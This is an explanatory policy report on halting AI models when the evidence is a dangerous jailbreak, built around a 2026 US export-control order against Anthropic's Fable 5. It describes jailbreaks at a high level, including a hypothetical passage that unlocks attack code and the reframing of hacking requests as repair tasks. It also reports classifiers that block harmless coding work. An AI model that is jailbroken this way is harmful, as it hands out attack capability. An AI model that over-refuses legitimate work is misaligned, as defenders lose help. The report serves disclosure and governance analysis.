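# Halting an AI model when the evidence against it is too dangerous to publish

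## Why the evidence for halting an AI model can be too dangerous to publish

Companies that build large AI models train them to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm, such as help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. The models sometimes fail to refuse, and a government may treat a failure as grounds for a halt, which is any official order that stops or restricts access to a model, from a short suspension to a permanent withdrawal. A government normally has to say why it is taking something away from a company. But the reason for a halt may be a piece of text that would let any reader repeat the failure, so a full explanation would do some of the damage the order was meant to prevent. Such text is hazardous evidence, which means evidence whose content would help people cause harm if it spread.

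In one hypothetical case, an independent security tester finds a 200-word passage that, when placed before almost any hacking request, makes a widely used model write attack code for the software that runs water-treatment plants. She sends the regulator the passage and a sample of the code. Two days later the regulator orders the developer to shut off access, citing only national security. The developer asks what it has to fix. A hospital that built its appointment system on the model asks how long the outage will last, and reporters ask whether anyone was in danger. The regulator's evidence is the passage and the code, which it can't safely give to reporters.

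Something close to this happened in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5, and the company shut it off for everyone. Two weeks later, the severity of the flaw was still in dispute, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Halting the model does not by itself make the evidence safe to publish. The attack code works without the model. The passage that unlocks the model is useless against it while it is switched off, but may work on other AI systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that failures, like ordinary software flaws, may carry over from one AI system to another. The developer also wants to switch the model back on, and the passage could then work on it again.

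### Terms

The tester's passage is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for many kinds of request, while a narrow one works for only a few. CNAS cites the "Do Anything Now" prompt from the early days of ChatGPT as an example of a universal jailbreak. Users could attach it to almost any forbidden question, whether about hacking or weapons.

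How much a jailbreak matters depends on which capabilities it unlocks. One that only makes a model swear unlocks none of the capabilities that *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes as dangerous. These include knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear matters, as well as psychological manipulation, AI research, and the kind of autonomy that makes loss of control more likely.

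In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the forms he described bear on halting a model. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs to cause harm. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public, which shows an adversary where to look.

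Bostrom's definition covers only true information. A mistaken report of a jailbreak is therefore not an information hazard, because it contains nothing to misuse. But a regulator who withholds the evidence gives a mistaken report the same protection as a sound one, and outsiders can't tell whether the report is sound.

Courts already have terms for handling evidence that one side may not see. Closed material is evidence that the court sees but the affected party does not. A gist is a summary that gives that party the substance of the case without the protected detail. In ex parte, in camera review, a judge reads one side's evidence in private, without the other side present. A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who sees the closed material and argues for the excluded party, but does not act as that party's lawyer. Lawyers developed these devices largely for intelligence secrets,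 where the affected party is often the person who must not learn the secret. A developer, by contrast, has to learn about a jailbreak to fix it.

### What reasons are for

The most practical benefit of stating a reason is that the affected party can point out what is wrong with it. In the invented case, the developer may know that free tools already produce the same attack code, or that the tester had a research account with weaker safeguards than the public gets. It may have blocked the passage a week earlier. These facts are the most likely to change the regulator's mind, but a developer told only "national security" cannot know they are relevant.

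Courts also need an agency's reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court treated it as settled that an agency must "disclose the basis" of its action so that judges can review it, and that judges ordinarily test the explanation the agency gave at the time against its own record.

The same case shows how requiring officials to give reasons can expose pretext, meaning a stated reason that is not the real one. The Secretary of Commerce said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The government's first version of the record was incomplete. After the parties agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material, the judges could see that the Secretary had started working towards the question about a week into his tenure, and that his staff had gone from agency to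 agency looking for one that would request it. The U.S. Supreme Court concluded that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. None of this would have come out if the Commerce Department had kept sole control over what the judges read, and a regulator who holds hazardous evidence has roughly that control.

Justice Thomas, dissenting on this point, wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He warned that opponents can allege a hidden motive behind almost any important decision, and a developer whose flagship model was halted would have a strong incentive to allege one. His worry is fair, but it seems to be a better argument against disputing motives than against disclosure. If someone competent has tested the jailbreak and found it serious, the regulator's private motives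 matter much less.

Published reasons also help developers outside the dispute, who learn what to test for and what would get a model halted. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) that a reason works as a kind of promise, because an official who gives one has partly committed to treating the next similar case the same way. Anthropic appealed to this kind of consistency when it objected to the Fable order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the standard to everyone would stop nearly all new model releases. Nobody can judge that objection without knowing what the standard was.

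Secret reasons keep some of the benefits of public ones. Deeks argues that giving secret reasons to cleared officials, judges or legislators is better than giving none, though she holds that public reasons are almost always preferable. An official who has to write the case down for any critical reader will probably think harder about it. Deeks cites the legal theorist Frederick Schauer's observation that judges sometimes say of a conclusion "it won't write", meaning that its reasons would not hold up once written down. Secrecy only partly removes this discipline, but it does much more harm to the correction of errors, which depends on the one party that secrecy usually shuts out. Deeks notes that private parties directly affected by national-security decisions almost never receive judges' secret reasons.

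### Five layers of evidence

The evidence in the tester's report has five parts, and some are more dangerous to publish than others, so the choice between publishing and withholding is less stark than it looks.

The regulator has little choice but to disclose that a finding exists, in this case that a tester got past the model's safeguards, because nobody can switch off a widely used model in secret. Even this disclosure carries some risk. Bostrom points out that showing that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it. He also points out that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the secret is worth having.

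Revealing the kind of harm, such as that the model wrote attacks on industrial software, is an attention hazard, and its size depends on how specific the wording is. An adversary learns almost nothing from the word "cyberattacks", but if the report names one brand of water-plant controller, he knows where to start.

The severity of a jailbreak can be described without revealing how to do it. CNAS proposes four measures: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working through long multi-step tasks, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. By these measures, the tester's passage works across one whole field, keeps working through long tasks, yields something attackers could not get elsewhere, and is known to one person and one regulator.

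In 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). One of its four components is discoverability. A technique scores zero on discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score if it is already public. A regulator that published the technique to justify halting a model would therefore raise the rating it was trying to prove.

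Anthropic released the scale after the government had halted its model. Under the scale's rules, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools is rated no higher than CJS-0, however widely it works. This rule is close to the argument Anthropic had made against the order. It may well be right, but a regulator would want someone other than Anthropic to have agreed to it. A published severity rating can also give attackers a little information. Anthropic lists the lack of any near-term fix as a ground for raising a rating, and a regulator who announced that ground would be telling attackers how long they had to use the jailbreak.

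**The test method** is an idea hazard, and the hardest layer to place. In the invented case, the tester ran an automated search against the model's public interface for three days. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* separates methods for testing dangerous capabilities from methods for drawing out more dangerous ones, and warns that the second sort could be sensitive to share. In February 2026, however, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, openly published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which works on models whose internals the attacker cannot see. CNAS credits it with opening an era of easier jailbreak discovery, and reports that two months later the institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Defenders can study a published method too, but a skilled attacker may be able to turn it into a working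 prompt in one afternoon.

A working prompt or exploit, such as the 200-word passage or the sample code, is a clear data hazard. Using it takes far less skill than finding it did.

### What each audience could be told

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants at a 2026 workshop supported sharing high-level findings widely and reserving the details for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted the level of detail to depend on each recipient's security clearance or legal mandate. The table applies this approach to the tester's report in one of several defensible ways.

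| Layer | Developer | Court | Legislature | Public | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finding exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kind of harm | In full | In full | In full | In general terms | In full |
| Severity | Rating and reasons | Rating and reasons | Rating and reasons | Rating only | Rating and reasons |
| Test method | Yes | Under seal | In closed session | After a fix, if at all | To security staff |
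| Passage and attack code | The passage, and enough code to confirm the result | Through an expert who has run it | No | No | The passage, if their models may be affected |

The developer gets nearly all the evidence because it owns the model, can probably find the tester's session in its own logs, and needs to see the problem to fix it. The attack code is a partial exception, because the company that needs all of it is the maker of the water-plant software.

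A judge has the strongest claim to see the proof but, as the court's column shows, receives less of it than a rival company does, because a judge would learn almost nothing from reading the passage. The court needs to know whether the passage works and how much it unlocks, so it needs a qualified person who has run it and will answer questions. The legislature has to judge whether the regulator uses its power sensibly, which requires severity ratings across many cases and hardly ever a prompt.

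For the public, the division follows a proposal by Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but letting researchers describe their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed.

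Sharing the evidence with other developers is difficult. They have no part in the dispute and they compete with the halted company, but they may need the most dangerous layer of the evidence to find out whether their own models fail in the same way. At present they often won't get it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, do not clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. They add that Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 does allow such warnings.

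Somebody also has to decide what goes in each cell, and that person may have something to hide. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information can become a cover for selective opacity. His remedy, designed for research papers rather than government orders, includes a public log entry for every restriction. Each entry lists the categories of material withheld, the date for reconsidering the restriction, and the names of the people who signed it. Such an entry reveals little beyond the first layer, and a challenger can see from it whom to argue with.

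### Two errors

A procedure for halting AI models can fail by stopping a safe model because of a claim that nobody has tested. Customers lose a service, the developer loses money and reputation, and people become more doubtful of the next real warning. Anthropic alleges that this happened to Fable 5, on evidence it had received only verbally. The risk would exist even if the regulator acted in good faith, because independent checking is rare in the field the reports come from. In a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found none whose central claim had been through an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break it. Ten papers, which he coded alone, are weak evidence, but a regulator would be unwise to assume that a jailbreak report has already been independently checked.

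The opposite error is to leave a dangerous model running because the proof can't be made public. This error is harder to observe because nothing visibly happens. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a similar case, though it involves a developer's failure to respond, not a regulator's. By his own account, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. His finding was too dangerous to publish, but only publication was sure to get it noticed. They add that most bounty agreements also keep researchers from telling governments, so a regulator may never learn that there was a reason to halt a model.

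If a regulator must publish its proof before acting, it will not act on the most dangerous findings, and if it may act on proof that nobody else sees, it will sometimes act on bad proof. Rules that reduce one of these errors tend to increase the other. A regulator can lift a mistaken halt, though it can't restore the weeks lost, but nobody can recall a published prompt. CNAS proposes that two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce and rate each reported jailbreak before the government chooses a response. This should reduce both errors, and it would catch reports that are wrong. It would do less to persuade a halted developer, because one part of the government would be vouching for another.

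## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations find and patch security flaws in their own software. The company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and the government had not objected, according to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

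That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it with White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, cite a source who says Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies contacted officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

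Accounts differ on how the government first contacted Anthropic on Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration started early in the day and spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Dario Amodei, the chief executive, around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials and argued that the bypass was narrow, but failed to persuade them. The formal order, a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. By about 10 pm nobody could use either model.

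Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. His letter also allowed their foreign employees and Anthropic's to use the model, but it did not cover Fable 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

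### A private letter with immediate effect

Lutnick used export control law, which Congress wrote mainly to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign militaries. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain civilian technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by putting the item on a public list. BIS can act faster by sending a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which notifies it of a new licence requirement. It can do this without first publishing a rule or inviting comments.

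Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent "is informed" letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually to stop sales to particular Chinese buyers, and that public restrictions often follow. This letter was broader than earlier ones because it covered every foreign national in the world. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter.

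*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. One lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using a country-specific provision to impose a worldwide licence requirement.

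The order became a general shutdown because of the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. So Anthropic could not comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses. It had to know the citizenship of every user, including those in the United States, and it had no reliable way to check. The order took effect at once, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times. Shutting off Fable 5 for everyone was probably the only safe way to comply.

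The case for switching off Mythos 5 is less clear, because Anthropic knew its few customers and could in principle have asked each of them to keep foreign staff from using the model. That would have been slow, and Anthropic's own foreign researchers would still have been locked out. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a ban might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

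### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

People use Fable 5 by sending prompts to a server, which returns text. They never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS had issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, saying that remote use of software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, presumably because the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

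One of two defenses of the order relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough access lets a foreign laboratory copy the model, then access begins to look like a transfer, and Anthropic itself has often warned about distillation by Chinese companies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations exclude that version from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of such copying doesn't make ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should do so for a model.

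Rozenshtein suggested a different theory, that the model's answers are the export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled items. An answer that helps someone build such a tool might therefore need a licence. Since an answer about French grammar would not need one, this theory supports a ban on all use only if Anthropic's filters can't be trusted to block the dangerous answers. The legality of the order would then depend on how bad the bypass was, which is what the evidence was about.

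Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the legal basis was at least plausible. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems stronger, because the letter offers little support for Rozenshtein's theory. Lutnick named the models themselves as the controlled item and did not identify any dangerous outputs or any controlled tools they might help someone build.

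### What a court could have examined

The judges in the census case could examine the Commerce Department's internal record because of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's export decisions from that law. Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, and for most complaints about agencies, Congress gives that consent in the Administrative Procedure Act. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), a dispute over computer files for 3D-printed guns, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that, because the act did not apply, Commerce's functions under the export statute were "in effect, judicially unreviewable".

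That ruling binds federal courts in the western states, but Legion LegalTech, a legal-software company, sued in Washington, DC, on 23 June to have the Fable order set aside. Legion used Fable 5 to run its product and had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had gone beyond the export statute altogether. Courts have sometimes heard such claims without relying on the Administrative Procedure Act, but they rarely succeed.

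Even if Legion had won, the case might have revealed nothing about Fable's safeguards, because a judge can decide whether remote use is an export from statutes and old advisory opinions, without reading the jailbreak report. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a challenger therefore has some chance of a hearing on the government's authority but very little chance of one on its evidence. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued to have it struck down.

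### Who received the evidence

Amazon's researchers wrote up their finding, and Amazon shared the report with administration officials on Thursday night. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials then consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about it and felt that they had "proof". This could mean that NSA staff reproduced the bypass, or only that someone there read the report overnight and found it credible. By Friday morning, senior White House staff were meeting about what to do.

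Anthropic got the substance of the evidence from Amazon, and much less from the government. In its statement on the evening of the order, Anthropic wrote that Lutnick's letter contained no specific details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The company probably had the right document, but it had to guess that this was the one to answer, and it could not know whether the government had other evidence.

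One outsider, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also read the report. Anthropic had sent it to her privately before the order and asked for her opinion. She has helped write international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

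On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the order, and asked who had carried them out and whether Commerce had held other companies' models to the same standard. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary. At the July hearing, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, which tests AI models.

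The public and Anthropic's customers received no official explanation at the time. They could read the order only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June.

### The competing accounts

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advised the administration, gave the fullest public statement of the government's side. In a post on X, which Rozenshtein quotes, he wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, which he described as allowing "operability of a cyber weapon." He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He presented the export controls as a reluctant last step and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

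Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It said that thousands of hours of testing before launch, some of it by the US government, had produced no universal jailbreak. It believes no company can yet block every narrow jailbreak.

Despite their tone, both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard and that Anthropic did not withdraw the model voluntarily. They disagree about how much harm the bypass made possible, a question qualified people can test. Anthropic's first account of what Amazon found was milder than its second. In its statement of 12 June, the company described the model finding flaws. On 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it added that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one.

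An administration official told Axios that the government was not acting against other companies' models because none of them, in the official's view, had reached the level set by Mythos. On this reasoning, it matters little that weaker models could match what Amazon got from Fable. The concern is that the safeguards restrict access to a very capable model, and someone had just shown that they could fail.

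The order may also have had a cause unrelated to the jailbreak. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says that officials never raised this when discussing the jailbreak and the controls. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, after a dispute over which foreign organisations Anthropic had admitted to Glasswing.

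Concern about foreign access would explain two odd features of the order. The order restricted access by nationality, although a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign one. It also covered Mythos 5, which never had Fable's full safeguards. But officials in a hurry would likely have made the same choices if they used the only legal tool that worked the same day, so these features are weak evidence that foreign access was the concern.

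Some observers suspected the order was retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting a separate Pentagon designation in court. Sacks denied any connection. Outsiders could not easily check who was right because they had no access to the government's evidence.

News reports also connected the order with a classified test. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* presented the test as helping to explain the ban. The story comes from Senator Mark Warner, who told a hearing on 11 June that the head of the NSA had told him Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim*, from a small security site, traced the claim to that one second-hand remark and found no published incident report or technical bulletin to support it. Even if Warner's account is accurate,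 it concerns what Mythos can do when someone with authorised access points it at a network. It doesn't show that a member of the public could get the same result from Fable, or that the test led to the order.

### The re-tests

Moussouris published her assessment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. As she describes the report, the researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it directly to look for security problems, but complied when they presented much the same work as a routine repair. The researchers then turned the output, by hand and in several steps, into scripts for testing the repairs.

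Moussouris concluded that the model had done what defenders need it to do, and that the researchers had not meaningfully bypassed a safeguard. Her description also helps explain why the two sides disagreed so sharply about the same output. To check that a repair works, a tester often has to attempt the attack and see it fail, but the same script may succeed against an unrepaired machine. Moussouris calls the script a test, Anthropic calls it a demonstration of an exploit, and Sacks may have been describing it when he wrote about a cyber weapon.

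Her review is the best outside evidence available, but Anthropic chose her and supplied the report. She reviewed that document and did not publish an independent reproduction, in which a qualified tester from neither side repeats the finding. More than 80 security professionals also signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Moussouris writes that her colleagues hadn't read the report, so their signatures are some evidence of how much defenders valued the model but very little evidence about the finding.

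Anthropic later ran the comparison itself and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, at least eight in all, could produce the single exploit demonstration, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has a stake in these results, but anyone with Amazon's report, including a rival, could easily check them by running the same models.

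If they are right, the output that Amazon obtained was not very dangerous. But they don't settle the government's other worry, that a technique which gets an easy task past the safeguards might also get a hard one past. Anthropic answers that it had set its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests, to block a wide range of probably harmless work as a safety margin, and that the technique worked only within that range. This is plausible, and a tester could check it by trying the same approach on steadily more dangerous tasks, but Anthropic's published account describes no such test.

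Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier with the government's help, and reports that it blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only the one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks variations. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many. Moussouris, who had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, complained afterwards about "trigger-happy guardrails".

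It is unclear how much the fix improved security. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, which by Anthropic's own tests can find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses the request, the user still gets the work done, just by a weaker model. That is sensible if Anthropic was right about the danger, but a rather weak remedy if the government was right.

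CAISI's opinion would carry more weight than either party's, but it has reached the public through Anthropic. The company writes that CAISI researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That wording is Anthropic's, and no CAISI test results accompany it. The statement also seems to conflict with Kessler's testimony, in which he named CAISI as the place where the government assesses such risks. If Anthropic reports CAISI's view fairly, CAISI thought highly even of the safeguards in place when Lutnick halted the model. Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be excellent overall and still have one serious gap. Even a one-page summary from CAISI would have shown whether its researchers thought so.

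### The terms of the return

Lutnick's letter of 30 June is based on three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the specific terms have not been disclosed. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so, and promised Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal.

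Anthropic separately announced that it would give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. He did not say whether the original finding had turned out to be as serious as officials believed on 12 June.

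### What stayed secret, and whether it had to

The government never published its legal reasoning, its factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk, or the standard Anthropic had to meet to have the order lifted. Publishing these would not have helped an attacker. Lutnick could have written that a tester had got past Fable's safeguards against hacking requests, that the department rated the result severe, and that it would lift the order once CAISI confirmed a fix. The statement Anthropic put out the same night revealed more than that would have.

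There was a better case for withholding the technique, at least until Anthropic had a fix, but it soon became public. Moussouris included the wording of the request in her post, and by 15 June Fortune (2026) was reporting that it was three words long. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in force for another fifteen days, during which the public could try the wording on other companies' models but not on Fable 5. The lack of any agreed procedure for bringing in an outside expert contributed to the disclosure. This was a serious leak if the finding was as grave as Sacks described it, but there was very little to protect if Moussouris was right.

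Amazon's full report probably contains details that should stay private, such as the complete prompts and the demonstration code, although flaws that were already known or planted in test code are less dangerous than new ones in software people use. Keeping the report from Anthropic made no sense, because Amazon had already given the company its findings. If officials had named the document and handed over a copy, Anthropic could have answered the actual case against it without endangering anyone's security.

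The NSA's assessment and any intelligence about Chinese access to Mythos are different. If suspicion of Chinese access contributed to the order, explaining it might have revealed how US agencies got their information, and courts have long experience of protecting such secrets. Even then, the government could have told Anthropic something. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that several weeks before the order, officials had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and that it quickly did so.

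## What US and EU rules on AI say about stopping a model and giving reasons

Ten days before Lutnick halted Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order on testing powerful AI models before release. The order gave officials no power to stop a model, and Lutnick used export law instead. The AI Act of 2024 gives the European Union that power and requires officials to tell the developer their reasons.

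### The executive order of 2 June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) deals mostly with hacking. It gave officials 60 days to produce classified tests of how good a model is at cyberattacks and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only advises.

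Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

A developer that takes part is not entitled to the results. Officials share their assessments "as appropriate", and the order's closing provisions rule out any right a company could enforce in court. So the NSA could conclude that a model is dangerously good at hacking without having to show the developer why.

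The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models, but the disclaimer covers only the order's own section on frontier models. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The order therefore leaves room for the government to block a release, and Lutnick's use of export controls did not contradict its text.

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA to find and validate software flaws and coordinate patches. Companies can choose whether to join. A jailbreak is not a software flaw in the usual sense, so the clearinghouse probably would not cover a report like Amazon's. This is unfortunate, because no other part of the order has officials validate individual findings.

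### What the White House kept private

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline and decided not to publish it. According to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the benchmarks and the threshold are classified but the framework is not. An official said that just because the framework was unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

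The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmarks, but there are good ones. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly and stay under the threshold. A collection of hard hacking tasks also shows what the NSA considers important, and some may rely on unpatched flaws. The case for classifying the threshold is less clear. Publishing it would give foreign governments some idea of what the United States regards as dangerous, but developers need to know it to plan a release.

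These reasons don't apply to the framework, which Axios expected to contain rules on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. An attacker could do very little with those rules. Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it was unclear whether officials were protecting national security or simply did not want comments from outside experts. She quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

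Developers may also feel pressure to follow voluntary rules. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to a cyber model the same month. A developer that had just seen Anthropic lose its newest product for more than two weeks would have had good reason to cooperate.

### The halt on CAISI's reports

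On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The *Journal* expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, replying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

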